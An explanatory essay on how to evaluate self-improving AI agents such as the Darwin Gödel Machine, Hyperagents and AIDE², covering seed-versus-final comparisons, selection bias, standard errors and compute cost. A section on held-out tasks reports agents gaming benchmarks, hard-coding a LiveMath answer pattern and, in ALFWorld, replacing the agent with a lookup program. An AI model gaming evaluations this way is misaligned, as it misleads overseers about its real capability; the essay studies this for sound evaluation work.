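# Which comparisons support which conclusions about agent self-improvement

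## Self-improving agents and how their gains are measured

An AI agent is a program that uses a language model to work through a task in many steps. A coding agent, for instance, reads the files of a software project, runs commands, checks the output and edits the code until it has a fix to submit. A self-improving agent also edits its own program. Since 2025, several research groups have built self-improving agents for coding and AI research and reported rising scores on standard tests.

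The idea of a self-improving agent is much older than language models. In 2003 Jürgen Schmidhuber described the Gödel machine, a theoretical program that rewrites any part of itself once it can prove that the rewrite will help, as Ren, Chen and colleagues recount in *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026). Nobody can supply such proofs for a practical agent. Current systems instead judge a rewrite by its score on test tasks, so the strength of any claim about the improvement depends on the quality of that score and what it is compared with.

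### Model and scaffold

An agent consists of a model and a scaffold. The model is the trained neural network, such as a version of Claude or GPT. It takes in text and returns text, and on its own it retains no information between calls and cannot open a file. The scaffold, which many papers call the harness, is the ordinary software around the model: prompts, memory, the tools the model may call, and the control logic that determines what happens after each reply. Ren and colleagues write the agent as a pair (θ, Σ), where θ is the model's parameters and Σ is the scaffold.

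A scaffold can be very small. *SWE-bench Verified*, a page documenting the research institute Epoch AI's own tests, describes a simple loop. The model takes one action, sees the output and a reminder of how much more text it may process, then takes the next action. It has a shell for running commands and two tools for changing files. More elaborate scaffolds make several attempts at a task and use another model call to pick which one to submit.

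When an agent rewrites its own scaffold, Σ changes but the network's weights, θ, stay the same. The rewrite can alter the text the network reads before it answers, the tools it can use, the number of attempts it gets and the rule for choosing among them. Under Ren and colleagues' definition, a change counts as self-improvement only if it lasts beyond the current task, so notes that an agent builds up during one task and then discards do not count.

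The amount a new scaffold can add to an unchanged model varies widely. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) reports that GPT-4 solved 2.7% of one set of coding tasks with an early scaffold and 28.3% with a later one. Some newer models also show a gap. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.5 solves 45.9% of the tasks in SWE-bench Pro, a harder coding test, with a standard scaffold and 55.4% with Claude Code, the scaffold its maker sells.

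Other recent tests found little or no gain. In *SWE-Serve* (2026), which tests engineering work on the software that runs AI models, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 both scored 75.5% with a minimal scaffold, compared with 73.6% and 69.8% respectively with their vendors' own scaffolds. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026) tested three open-weight models in three scaffolds each and found that the scaffold mainly affected token use. Kimi K3 used 1.3 million tokens (word fragments) per solved task in one scaffold and 2.6 million in another.

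The survey *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026) lists scores for GPT-4o that range from 23.2% to 38.8% depending on the scaffold, while its two scores for Gemini 3 Pro, 74.2% and 76.2%, differ by only 2 points. The settings do not always match, so these scores are weak evidence that scaffolds matter less for newer models. Still, the older models in self-improvement experiments may have had more to gain from a better scaffold than current models do.

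### One round of the Darwin Gödel Machine

The usual reference point is the Darwin Gödel Machine (DGM), which Zhang, Hu and colleagues presented in *Darwin Gödel Machine* (2025). A run begins with a single seed agent, which is deliberately simple. It is a model with a shell and an editing tool that can only view or overwrite whole files. An archive holds the seed and every usable descendant. The run lasts 80 rounds, and each round produces one new agent.

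A round starts with the choice of a parent from the archive. The draw is random but weighted. An agent with success rate α and n working children gets the weight

w = 1/(1 + e^(−10(α − 0.5))) × 1/(1 + n)

The first factor favours agents with high scores, and the second favours agents with few children. An agent that scores 50% and has three working children has a weight of 0.125. An agent that scores 30% and has none has a weight of 0.119, so it is almost as likely to be chosen as a parent. Every agent with less than a perfect score has some chance of being chosen.

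A separate model, OpenAI's o1, then makes the diagnosis. It receives the parent's code, the log of a task the parent failed, the parent's attempted fix, the benchmark's hidden tests and the test results. Its instructions are to pick one improvement that would help on any codebase and write it up as a GitHub issue, the form programmers use to request changes. Information from the hidden tests therefore enters the improvement process, although the agent never sees those tests while solving a task. Zhang and colleagues read logs and code changes by hand and found no sign of memorised answers.

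The parent then treats the issue as a coding task and edits its own code to address it, which produces the child. An improver is an agent that proposes and writes changes to an agent. In DGM, the parent shares this role with o1, which proposes the changes that the parent writes.

The edits are small changes that a human engineer might make in an afternoon. One let the editing tool show a chosen range of lines. Another made the agent check its fix before submitting it and try again, up to three attempts in all, if the fix was empty or changed only test files. *The Darwin Gödel Machine*, an account by Sakana AI, which co-developed the system, also mentions a record of earlier attempts and why they failed.

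Scoring happens in stages because full tests are expensive. On the benchmark SWE-bench Verified, each child first attempts 10 tasks, mainly to check that it still works. If it does, it attempts 50 more. Only a child that solves over 40% of those 60 and ranks among the top two in the archive attempts another 140.

Last, the child enters the archive if it runs and can still edit a codebase, even if it doesn't beat its parent. Zhang and colleagues keep weak agents because they may have good descendants. The final agent reported in the paper is the one with the highest score in the archive at the end.

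The agent cannot change the model, the diagnosis step, the rule for choosing parents, the archive or the benchmark used in this loop. Zhang and colleagues state openly that the design assumes an agent that scores better on coding tasks should also be better at rewriting itself, because rewriting an agent is itself a coding task.

### Hyperagents and AIDE²

Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Hyperagents*, object that people wrote DGM's diagnosis step for coding and that DGM's agents cannot change it. A hyperagent combines a task agent, which solves the tasks, and a meta agent, which makes the improvements, in one editable program. The meta agent receives the code, the results of earlier evaluations and the number of rounds left, and it may change any part of the program, including itself. A round can therefore improve both the task solver and the method of finding improvements, for example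 by adding a lasting memory of earlier rounds. This matters most outside coding, where getting better at the task need not make an agent better at editing code. The experiments include predicting whether a conference accepted a paper, writing reward functions for a simulated robot and grading solutions to olympiad mathematics problems. *Hyperagents* keeps DGM's archive. The model stays fixed throughout, and parent selection stays fixed in the main experiments.

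*Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues at Weco AI, 2026) describes AIDE², a system that improves a research agent. The agent is a program that repeatedly tries to improve a piece of code on a given metric until it has spent a fixed budget in dollars. The inner loop runs this agent on a set of AI research and engineering tasks. The agent sees a public score while it works, then submits one solution per task, which the system grades on private data the agent has never seen. The average across tasks is the agent's grade. The outer loop rewrites the best agent so far and adopts the new version only if its grade is higher, so a weak version does not become a parent as it can in DGM.

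In the main AIDE² run, a separate research agent rewrites the agents being improved. Weco's engineers developed this research agent over two years, and it runs on Claude Opus 4.7, while the agents it rewrites run on Gemini 3 Flash. "Recursive" here means that each accepted rewrite becomes the starting code for the next one. The private grades are hidden from the research agent, but the outer loop uses them to select versions, so a version can still win partly by luck.

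### Benchmarks, success rates and standard errors

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a fixed way of grading the answers. SWE-bench Verified contains 500 tasks from 12 open-source Python projects. Each comes from a real bug report or feature request that a programmer has since resolved. The agent gets the text of the report and the code from before the fix. Its solution must pass two groups of tests that the agent cannot see, those that failed before the human fix and those that already passed. OpenAI had 93 software developers screen the tasks for unclear descriptions and unfair tests.

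DGM's experiments use 200 of the 500 tasks. According to the task list, these come from only three of the 12 projects, and about three quarters are from the web framework Django.

OpenAI has stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified. Its *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 tasks that one strong model did not solve reliably. Engineers found serious flaws in 59.4% of them. OpenAI also got recent models to reproduce the human fixes, or details of the task text, from memory. The four tasks it prints as examples of this recall are all in DGM's subset, although the models that recalled them are newer than the Claude 3.5 Sonnet that DGM used.

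When two agents call the same model, both can draw on the same memorised material, so memorisation probably distorts the difference between their scores less than the scores themselves. Comparisons between agents with different models do not have this protection.

Polyglot is smaller and less well known, so its tasks are less likely to be in a model's training data. Epoch AI's *Aider Polyglot* describes it as 225 of the hardest problems from Exercism, a website for programming practice, in C++, Go, Java, JavaScript, Python and Rust. On the public leaderboard, a model that fails its first attempt sees the test results and gets a second attempt. DGM's agents get one attempt and never see the results, so scores from the leaderboard and the DGM paper are not directly comparable.

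On both benchmarks the measure is the success rate, the share of tasks solved. It comes with a margin of chance, because another sample of similar tasks would have given a somewhat different figure. The standard error expresses the typical size of that difference. For a success rate p on n independent tasks it is

SE = √(p(1 − p)/n)

An agent that solves 100 of 200 tasks has a success rate of p = 0.5 and a standard error of √(0.5 × 0.5/200), which is about 0.035, or 3.5 percentage points. A range of roughly two standard errors either side, here 43% to 57%, covers the true rate in about 95% of such tests. At the same success rate, the standard error is 16 points on 10 tasks, 6.5 points on 60 and 2.2 points on 500. DGM's 40% threshold after 60 tasks is therefore a rough filter, and an agent whose true rate is 35% will sometimes pass it.

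The difference between two agents' scores is noisier than either score. If both agents score near 50%, each on a separate set of 200 tasks, the standard error of the difference is about 5 percentage points. It is usually smaller when both attempt the same tasks, because a task that is hard for one agent tends to be hard for the other.

The formula also does not correct for selection bias, the inflation that comes from testing many versions and reporting the highest score. It does not show how much the result would vary if the whole search were repeated. Measuring that variation requires repeated runs, so *Hyperagents* runs each method five times.

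### What a score is compared with

Suppose an agent solves 50% of those 200 tasks. Whether this is an improvement depends on the score it is compared with, and the comparator is whatever supplies that score. The result would be a large gain over a seed agent that solved 30%. Against an agent that people had designed and tuned, which solved 48%, the difference would be well within chance. Against the best available agent, which solved 70%, it would be a shortfall of 20 points.

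A description of the comparator should include the conditions under which it was tested. When Epoch AI upgraded its scaffold, test environments and token limits in February 2026, the same models scored significantly higher when re-tested. Their old scores would have been too low a baseline for an agent tested under the new conditions.

Model rankings can also change with the scaffold. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) measures how consistently models rank across scaffolds, and its coefficient ranges from 0.15 on a web-browsing benchmark to 0.85 on one about reproducing research. For a related reason, SWE-bench has a full leaderboard that ranks whole systems with any scaffold, and a separate list that tests every model in the same minimal scaffold. Rewriting a scaffold changes the whole system, so the full leaderboard is the more natural place to look for competing systems.

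Papers on self-improving agents make four different claims:

1. The final agent beats the seed agent from which its run started.
2. The final agent matches an agent whose scaffold people designed and tuned.
3. The final agent beats the best agent available at the time.
4. The improvement continues, and earlier improvements make later ones larger, faster or cheaper to find.

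## Four claims about self-improvement and the comparison each requires

The four claims are easier to compare as inequalities. Let S be the true score of the seed agent, F that of the final agent, H that of a particular human-engineered agent, and B that of the best available agent. "Best available" means the highest-scoring agent in a stated set, at a stated date and under stated conditions.

A true score is the average score an agent would get over an unlimited number of tasks of the relevant kind. Ren and colleagues define capability similarly, as an expected score on held-out tasks, meaning tasks that played no part in producing or selecting the agent. An experiment can only estimate a true score, but even someone who knew S and F exactly would not know whether the agent matched human engineering.

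The second claim also needs a parity margin m, the largest shortfall that still counts as a match. Researchers have to set it before the test. It is 3 points in all the invented cases below.

| Claim | Condition | What researchers have to measure |
|---|---|---|
| The final agent beats the seed | F > S | The final agent and the seed |
| It matches human engineering | F ≥ H − m | The final agent and a named human-engineered agent |
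| It beats the best available agent | F > B | The final agent and the strongest agents in the stated set |
| Improvement continues and compounds | No condition on a single pair of scores | The versions along the run, and a run without the benefit of earlier improvements |

The fourth claim is about rates, so two scores are not enough to test it. Suppose two runs both start at 20% and end at 50% after four rounds. The first goes 20, 35, 44, 48, 50, with gains of 15, 9, 4 and 2 points. The second goes 20, 22, 26, 34, 50, with gains of 2, 4, 8 and 16. S and F are the same in both, but the gains shrink in the first run and grow in the second. Even the second pattern could be a coincidence, if the improver happened to find its best idea last. To show that the earlier improvements caused the later ones, researchers need to know how the run would have gone without the earlier ones.

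*Toward Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI* (Luo, Bai and colleagues, 2026) sets out a similar series of claims for robots and attaches a comparison to each. The first claim is that the robot performs better than before. The second is that something the robot retained helps a later learner, the third is that a revised training procedure teaches better than the old one, and the fourth is that the improver itself gets better. Luo and colleagues state that evidence for an earlier claim does not establish a later one.

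All of their comparisons are between versions of one system, with and without some change. The series does not include H or B, so a robot could pass every comparison and still do worse than one that engineers had programmed by hand. The reporting checklist that Ren and colleagues recommend for self-improving agents also leaves these out. It includes the initial score, learning curves, results on held-out tasks and costs, but no human-engineered or best available agent. A paper could follow the whole checklist and still leave readers unable to assess the second and third claims.

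### Why beating the seed entails none of the other claims

The first of the argument's three premises is that F > S compares only two numbers, and its truth does not depend on what other agents exist.

The second is that H and B depend on work outside the run. If another team releases a much better agent, B rises, but S and F don't change. The only link between S and B is that B cannot be lower than S if the seed is one of the available agents.

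The third premise is true by the definition of entailment. One claim entails another only if the second is true in every possible case where the first is true, so a single case where the first is true and the second is false refutes the entailment.

Let S = 20, F = 50, H = 60 and B = 70. The agent beats its seed by 30 points. It would need at least 57 to match the human-engineered agent, so it falls 7 points short. It would need more than 70 to beat the best available agent. The fourth claim can also fail on these numbers, for example, if the agent acquired a decent editing tool in the first round, which took it from 20 to 50, and the next 79 rounds added nothing.

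Parity does not imply superiority either. If F were 58, the agent would match the human-engineered one but still be 12 points behind the best.

One published result resembles the first case. *SelfImprove-Bench* (Xu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) ran three self-improvement methods on six games and compared the improved agents with three general-purpose agents, Codex, Claude Code and DeepSeek Harness. On a game labelled MC, a method called AHE raised its agent's score on unseen tasks from 0.505 to 0.720, but Claude Code still beat all of the improved agents. On each of the other five games, one of the improved agents came first. The MC result rests on very few tasks, but it illustrates how an agent can clearly improve on its seed and still score below one engineered by people.

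The stronger claims may still be true in a particular paper. An agent whose score rose from 20 to 50 may well be the best in the world if everyone else's agents score 40, but the reader needs H or B to find out.

### What the stronger claims entail

An agent that beats the best available agent also beats the seed, provided that the seed is in the set of available agents. B is the highest score in that set, so B ≥ S, and if F > B, then F > S. For the same reason, an agent with F > B at least matches any human-engineered agent in the set.

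The proviso matters because a set can easily leave out the seed. Suppose researchers use the agents on a public leaderboard as their set, and the best of them scores 70. Their seed runs on a newer model that nobody has submitted to the leaderboard, and it scores 75. If the run produces an agent that scores 72, that agent beats everything on the leaderboard but is worse than the seed. The researchers can avoid this by adding the seed to the set.

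An agent can reach parity without beating the seed, because the seed may already have been at parity. Suppose the seed scores S = 59, the human-engineered agent H = 60 and the final agent F = 58, with a margin of m = 3 points. The final agent matches human engineering within the margin, but it is slightly worse than the seed. This could easily happen if researchers used a polished commercial agent as the seed. Parity guarantees an improvement over the seed only if the seed starts below the parity threshold (S < H − m), in which case F ≥ H − m > S.

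Sustained improvement entails beating the seed, because if each version is better than the one before, then S < F₁ < F₂ < … < F. It does not entail parity with a human-engineered agent or superiority over one. For example, a run that scores 20, 21, 23, 27 and 35 doubles its gain every round but ends 25 points below a human-engineered agent that scores 60.

An agent can keep improving forever without reaching 60. If its gains halve every round, as in 20, 30, 35, 37.5 and so on, it will never reach even 40. If its gains keep growing, it will eventually pass 60, but that is a forecast about versions that do not exist yet, and the claim of parity is about the agent that the researchers have produced.

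The converse does not hold either. One very good rewrite can make an agent better than every available alternative, even if the next hundred rewrites are all useless.

"F > S" is the weakest of the four claims, with some qualifications. Superiority (with the seed in the set) and sustained improvement both entail it, but it entails neither, so it is at least as likely to be true as either. Parity entails it only if the seed starts below the threshold. Without that assumption, the two claims are logically independent. The seed often does start below the threshold, because researchers tend to start from simple agents. *RSI-Env* (2026), for example, pairs its model with a deliberately minimal scaffold.

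*From Seed AI to Technological Singularity via Recursively Self-Improving Software* (2015) uses "weak" in an older, different sense, calling ordinary improvement weak and recursive improvement strong. A program that buys itself more memory improves weakly, because it gets no better at improving itself. To count as strong, it would have to engineer a faster kind of memory. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (2026), a survey of 1,250 papers, also separates bounded self-refinement from open-ended recursive improvement and finds that they have different evidence bases.

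Both distinctions separate the first claim from the fourth. Neither concerns how good the agent is compared with other agents, so an agent could improve only weakly in the 2015 sense and still outperform all the others.

### Splitting a gain into two parts

When H is known, the gain over the seed splits into two parts. Subtract H from F − S and add it back:

F − S = (H − S) + (F − H)

The first part, H − S, is the improvement over the seed that people had already achieved with the human-engineered agent. The second, F − H, is the difference between the final agent and the human-engineered one. It is positive if self-improvement went further than people had, and negative if it fell short. With S = 20, F = 50 and H = 60, the gain of 30 points is the 40 points that people had already achieved, minus a shortfall of 10.

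Only the first part contains S. Researchers who start from a weaker seed and reach the same final agent will therefore report a larger gain, although the agent is no better:

| Seed (S) | Final (F) | Human-engineered (H) | Gain (F − S) | Already covered (H − S) | Net difference (F − H) | Share of the gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 45 | 50 | 60 | 5 | 15 | −10 | 33% |
| 20 | 50 | 60 | 30 | 40 | −10 | 75% |
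| 5 | 50 | 60 | 45 | 55 | −10 | 82% |

The gain is nine times larger in the last row than in the first, and the shortfall is 10 points in every row.

The table is based on all three runs ending at 50. A weaker seed may also be worse at editing code, so its run might finish lower, but the reported gain could still be larger. For example, a run from 5 to 45 produces a worse agent than a run from 20 to 50, but its gain is 40 points rather than 30.

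A mild version of this appears in *SelfImprove-Bench*, where each method starts from its own scaffold. On unseen instances of a game called Farm, a method called ACE gained more than another method, HyperAgents, but finished with a lower score. ACE rose by 0.148, from 0.997 to 1.145, while HyperAgents rose by 0.131, from 1.048 to 1.179.

The last column of the table divides the gain by the distance from the seed to the human-engineered agent. Xu and colleagues report their results this way, as a "headroom-closed index", (F − S)/(R − S), where R is a reference score. The index improves on the raw gain because, if R is the score of a human-engineered agent that starts out ahead of the seed, the index is above 100% exactly when the final agent beats the human-engineered one. But below 100%, a weak seed still makes the result look better, as the rise from 33% to 82% illustrates.

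The meaning of the index also depends on the reference. The scores that Xu and colleagues report for Farm imply a reference of 1.179, which is HyperAgents' final score. An index of 100% on Farm therefore means matching the best of the three self-improving agents, and doesn't indicate parity with human engineering. The index also exaggerates changes when the seed's score is already close to the reference. The seed had little room to improve on repeated tasks in MC, so when AHE's score fell from 0.903 to 0.728, the index was −179.4%.

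AIDE², Weco's system for improving a research agent, supplies all three scores needed for a real split. Srikanth and colleagues graded the seed at 0.703, the final agent at 0.778 and the research agent that Weco's engineers had built at 0.749. The split is

0.075 = 0.046 + 0.029

About three fifths of the gain matches what the engineers had already achieved, and two fifths goes beyond it. The two-fifths figure is probably somewhat too high, because the final agent was selected as the best of about a hundred versions, which biases its grade upward, while the human-engineered agent's grade does not have this bias. Held-out tasks give a better estimate of F − H.

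The split is only arithmetic and does not imply that the agent rediscovered what the engineers had done and then added something new. An agent can match the human-engineered agent's score with a quite different scaffold, which may lack half of the engineers' features and have others instead.

### When a large gain is evidence for a stronger claim

A defender of the first comparison could object that entailment is too strict a standard, since empirical papers rarely prove their conclusions logically. They could add that a 30-point gain makes it more likely that the agent is also good by other standards.

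The objection is right about the standard. The question is then how much more likely. In odds form, Bayes' rule is

odds of the claim after seeing the gain = odds before × P(gain | claim true) / P(gain | claim false)

The fraction at the end is the likelihood ratio. It compares the probability of seeing such a gain if the stronger claim is true with the probability of seeing it if the claim is false. The size of the gain matters only through this ratio.

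Suppose that, before seeing any results, a reader gives the final agent a 20% chance (odds of 1 to 4) of matching human engineering. Suppose also that the agent started from a very basic seed, and that among runs from such seeds, 60% of those that match human engineering gain at least 30 points, as do 40% of those that fall short. Seeing a gain of at least 30 points then has a likelihood ratio of 1.5, which raises the reader's estimate from 20% to about 27%.

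Suppose instead that the seed is already a good agent, and that gains of 30 points occur in 30% of the runs that reach parity and 1% of those that do not. The likelihood ratio is then 30, which raises the same 20% prior probability of parity to 88%.

What separates these two cases is the distance from the seed to the human-engineered agent. Subtracting S from both sides of the parity condition gives

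F − S ≥ (H − S) − m

The final agent reaches parity exactly when its gain is at least H − S minus the margin. If a reader has good reason to think that H is at most 10 points above S, a gain of 30 points is enough to conclude parity, since the final agent must be at least 20 points ahead. If H could be anywhere from 10 to 60 points above S, the same gain could leave the final agent anywhere from 20 points ahead to 30 points behind. The objection therefore succeeds when independent evidence shows that the seed was already close to the comparator, and that evidence usually comes from testing the comparator or something like it.

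Deliberately choosing a weak seed weakens the inference from a large gain. Zhang and colleagues kept the Darwin Gödel Machine's first agent simple so that any self-improvement would be easy to see. This is sensible for testing whether the method works at all, but it makes a large gain likely whether or not the final agent matches human engineering, which pushes the likelihood ratio towards 1.

A high final score can also support parity, because no agent can score above 100%. *Mendel Gödel Machine* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports that rewriting the scaffold raised the model Qwen3.6-35B-A3B from 50.8% to 93.3% on the coding benchmark Polyglot. If 93.3% is close to the agent's true score, no comparator can be more than about 6.7 points ahead on the same tasks. Someone who had set a parity margin of 7 points could then accept parity with a human-engineered agent without testing one.

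But the final score supports that inference, regardless of the gain. An agent that went from 5% to 47.5% would also have gained 42.5 points, and a human-engineered agent might score twice as high. Even a high score wouldn't show that the agent is superior, since another agent could score 95%.

Once a paper has reported F, the seed's score is relevant to parity only if it helps us estimate H. If the seed did badly because the tasks are very hard for the model, then a human-engineered agent with the same model probably finds them hard too, and H is likely to be low. If the seed did badly because the researchers gave it a poor editing tool, its score doesn't help us estimate H. A reported gain alone doesn't show which explanation is correct.

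A large total gain does not by itself show that self-improvement compounds, because one big jump in the first round can produce the same total as steady acceleration. The reader needs the score after each round to tell them apart.

### A benchmark that names its comparator

Chi, Li and colleagues (2026) are unusually explicit about what they compare in *AI4AI-Bench*. An agent gets a research repository containing code that trains or modifies another AI model, and has four hours on one GPU to improve the algorithm. The agent does not rewrite itself. The ten repositories cover tasks from fine-tuning a language model to removing some of its weights. When the time is up, the benchmark runs the submitted code from scratch for up to 12 hours and scores the resulting model with an evaluator that the agent could not use.

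Chi and colleagues compare the rewritten code with the repository's original algorithm, using the same hardware, time limit and evaluator so that only the source code differs. The rewrite counts as an improvement if its final score is higher than the original's, or lower for metrics where lower is better. This is the condition F > S, with the original algorithm in place of the seed.

They also say that the comparator is not a published score, which someone might have obtained under other conditions, or an official model release, which an agent could beat by collecting more data. Nor is it an attempt by a human expert, so the comparison "makes no claim about where human performance lies".

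Chi and colleagues score all ten tasks on one scale, where 0 is a model that has learned nothing useful, 0.1 is the original algorithm and 1 is the best possible result. Across 290 attempts by six AI systems, the mean score was 0.166, and the best system averaged 0.250. Of the 290 attempts, 124 (43%) scored below 0.1, which means they did worse than the algorithm they started from. Beating that algorithm is a real test when each attempt submits one piece of code and cannot use final scores to choose which one.

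Chi and colleagues call their baseline the strictest one available. It is strict in that it rules out other explanations for a win, such as extra computing time, but that doesn't make it hard to beat. One task is to remove about 70% of a language model's weights while doing as little damage as possible. The original recipe removes them in a single pass with no further training, which leaves the model with a perplexity of 53.4 (perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text, so lower is better). One submission changed the rule for choosing the weights and then trained the smaller model to imitate the full one, which reduced perplexity to just over 13.

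Another task is to train a model to solve box-pushing puzzles. The original algorithm solved 17% of them. Several submissions solved all of them after replacing trial-and-error learning with training on examples of optimal moves.

These gains are large and well controlled. But a human engineer with the same four hours might also have thought of adding a round of training or copying a solver's moves. Without a human attempt there is no H, so nobody can tell how much of the gains people would have achieved anyway.

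Chi and colleagues mostly keep their conclusions within this limit, but their closing judgement goes a little beyond it. They write that today's agents recover a competent default instead of designing past it. To establish what counts as a competent default, they would need to know what competent engineers produce under the same rules, which a comparison with the original algorithm does not show.

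## Improvement over the agent's own starting version

Almost every paper on self-improving agents reports a gain over the seed, the agent's starting version. This comparison takes little extra work because the researchers already have the seed and its score from the start of the run. It can still mislead if the two agents ran under different conditions, or if the researchers report the same score they used to pick the final agent.

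A sound test of whether the final agent beats the seed (F > S) runs both with the same model, on the same tasks and at about the same cost per task. Once the final agent has been selected, researchers score both agents again on held-out tasks. Without this second scoring, part of the gain may come from selecting an agent that scored well by luck. If the models differ, the gain may come from the newer model. If the final agent spends five times as much on each task, the seed might have done as well with five attempts per task.

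If the final agent is scored on a different set of tasks, the starting agent needs to be scored on that set too. *Hyperagents* (Zhang et al.) reports five Polyglot runs in which the median score rose from 14.0% for the starting agent to 34.0% for the final agent on the 50 tasks used in the search, and from 8.4% to 26.7% on the full benchmark. Both agents did worse on the full benchmark, so the gain shrank only from 20.0 to 18.3 points. Subtracting the starting agent's score on the 50 tasks from the final agent's score on the full benchmark would have given a gain of only 12.7 points.

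### Selection bias: eighty variants and no improvement

Suppose a run produces 80 variants of an agent, and each has a true success rate of 20%, the same as the starting version. The researchers test each variant on 60 tasks and report the one that scores highest.

The standard error of each score is √(0.2 × 0.8/60), or about 5.2 percentage points. Most variants will score between 15% and 25%, but with 80 of them a few will be very lucky. The highest of 80 independent draws from a normal distribution lies, on average, 2.43 standard deviations above the mean, so the best variant should score about

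20% + 2.43 × 5.2% ≈ 32.5%

The normal distribution is only an approximation here, and the average best score is about 33%, or 20 tasks out of 60, when calculated with exact binomial probabilities. The run appears to have gained 12 or 13 points, although no agent in it is better than the seed. The winner's expected score on 60 new tasks is 20%.

More tasks reduce the bias. With 200 tasks per variant, the best of the 80 would score about 27%, and with 500 it would score about 24%. Testing fewer variants helps less, since the best of 10 variants on 60 tasks would still score about 28%.

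The example treats the 80 scores as independent. Real variants usually attempt the same tasks, including some that nearly all of them solve and some that nearly none do, so chance affects their scores less and the bias is usually smaller. Real variants also differ in quality, so the winner is probably better than average as well as lucky. The researchers have to score it again to find out how much of its lead is due to luck.

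### The Darwin Gödel Machine's gains

DGM's run also produced 80 agents, and its best score on SWE-bench Verified rose from 20.0% to 50.0%. Selection bias can't explain a gain that large. Even if all 80 agents had attempted 200 tasks each and none had truly improved, the best would have scored only about 27%.

The bias may still have inflated the 50%. If all 80 agents had shared one true success rate and had all attempted 200 tasks, a best score of 50% would imply a true rate of about 41% or 42%. The real inflation is probably smaller, because an agent had to rank among the top two before it attempted all 200 tasks, so the true gain is probably more than 20 points.

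A direct check would score an agent on 300 tasks in SWE-bench Verified that the run did not use. Zhang and colleagues estimate that 60 tasks cost about $350, so this would cost roughly $1,750 per agent, compared with about $22,000 for the whole run.

On Polyglot, the agent's gain over its starting version was almost a third smaller on the full set of 225 tasks than on the 50 tasks used in the search. The score rose from 14.0% to 38.0% on the 50 tasks, a gain of 24 points, and from 14.2% to 30.7% on the full set, a gain of 16.5 points.

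The full set still includes the 50 search tasks. If the final agent again solved 19 of them, it solved about 50 of the other 175, or 29%. The same calculation for the seed gives 14%. The gain on the other 175 tasks is then about 14 points, still more than three standard errors.

Repeating the whole search does not remove the bias, because each run's score is still the highest of many. Zhang and colleagues ran DGM three times on Polyglot and got a mean of 40.7% with a standard deviation of 2.3 points. Scores of 38%, 42% and 42% would produce these figures, and all three are possible on 50 tasks, so they are probably scores on the 50 search tasks. DGM seems to find an agent that scores about 40% on those tasks quite reliably.

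### Held-out tasks that share a shortcut

Held-out tasks correct for lucky selection. They don't help if the agent has learned a trick that works on the whole benchmark.

*Harness-Delta Attribution* (Ding, Lu and colleagues, 2026) found such a trick in LiveMath, a multiple-choice test of research-level mathematics. In 21 of the 35 questions that the search used, one option was a statement that another option was correct but that a stronger result could be proven. This statement was the right answer all 21 times. Three self-improvement methods discovered the pattern and wrote it into the scaffold. One added a rule that searched for the wording, and another added an instruction to choose the statement without solving the problem.

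The held-out questions had the same flaw. With its new scaffold, a very small model correctly answered all 53 questions that contained the option, but only 22 of the other 71. On its own, the overall score of 60% would have looked like good evidence of mathematical ability.

ALFWorld, a benchmark of simulated household tasks, produced a more extreme case. The scaffold for the same small model grew from 66 lines of code to 503 and solved every task in the search set, but it no longer called the model. Claude Opus 4.8, which wrote the rewrites, had replaced the agent with a fixed program that looked up where each kind of object usually is. The evolved ALFWorld scaffolds also did very well on held-out tasks, including types that Ding and colleagues had excluded from the search. F > S is true in this case, but it is hard to call the result a better use of the model.

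Ding and colleagues propose splitting a gain over the seed into three parts:

F − S = O + T + G

O, the part due to overfitting, is measured by how far the final agent's score drops when the shortcuts found in it are disabled. T is measured by how far the seed's score rises when it gets the final agent's computing budget per task. G, the remainder, is an upper limit on the general improvement, since some shortcuts may have been missed. An AI agent does most of this analysis, and a person checks its proposals.

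Of 25 combinations of model, benchmark and self-improvement method, 21 showed a statistically significant gain on the search tasks. On average, overfitting accounted for 54% of the gain and extra computing for 14%. These averages depend heavily on the choice of benchmarks, because 13 of the 21 cases come from LiveMath or ALFWorld. Shortcuts were found in only one of the five significant cases on SWE-bench, where they accounted for 23% of the gain.

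In two of the other SWE-bench cases, Ding and colleagues found neither shortcuts nor extra computing, so they assigned the whole gain, 8.3 points in one case and 12.5 in the other, to the remainder, G. But both evolved scaffolds did worse than the seeds on held-out tasks, so a gain assigned to G may not carry over to new tasks. Selection bias would produce this pattern even if the code contained no shortcuts, so auditing the code can't replace a second scoring.

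### Cost per task

A new scaffold can also raise the score by using more compute on each task. Suppose a seed solves 20% of tasks in one attempt. If it made three independent attempts and could always recognise a correct answer, it would solve 1 − 0.8³ ≈ 49%. Real agents gain much less from extra attempts, because they tend to fail the same tasks each time and have to judge their own answers.

In *Rethinking the Evaluation of Harness Evolution for Agents*, Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) compared repeated attempts with self-improvement on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a set of 89 tasks that an agent carries out through a command line. They used three models, with a starting scaffold that provided only a shell, and gave every method a budget of five attempts or rounds per task. The starting scaffold averaged 68.2%. When the model made five attempts and picked one itself, the average was 72.3%. After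 five rounds of rewriting the scaffold without access to the tests, the average was 67.4%.

Both methods did better with access to the tests. Repeated attempts with the seed scaffold reached 82.0%, up from 67.6% for a single attempt, and the rewritten scaffolds reached 69.7%. The 82.0% overstates what a user would get, because the tests picked out a correct attempt whenever there was one. Even so, comparing the rewritten scaffolds only with the seed's single attempt would have shown a gain that the seed scaffold could easily have beaten by trying again.

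Some of DGM's rewrites have the agent make more attempts at a task and pick the best one. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the better agents cost more per task than the starting agent, although some expensive agents do worse than cheaper ones. The published gain therefore comes from both better tools and higher spending.

Learning when to try again seems to be an improvement in itself. A scaffold that retries only when its first fix is empty may use money better than one that always makes three attempts. A fair test gives the starting agent the same budget per task as the final agent and lets it make repeated attempts. If the final agent still does better, it has found a better use for the money than repeated attempts.

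### What a weak seed does to the size of the gain

Even a gain that passes all these checks may be large mainly because the seed was poor. For example, the editing tool in DGM's seed could change a file only by overwriting all of it. With it, the model had to write out all 1,000 lines of a 1,000-line file to correct one, and any slip could break something else. The model could also have edited files through shell commands, but the tool was the obvious way to do it, and it was slow and error-prone.

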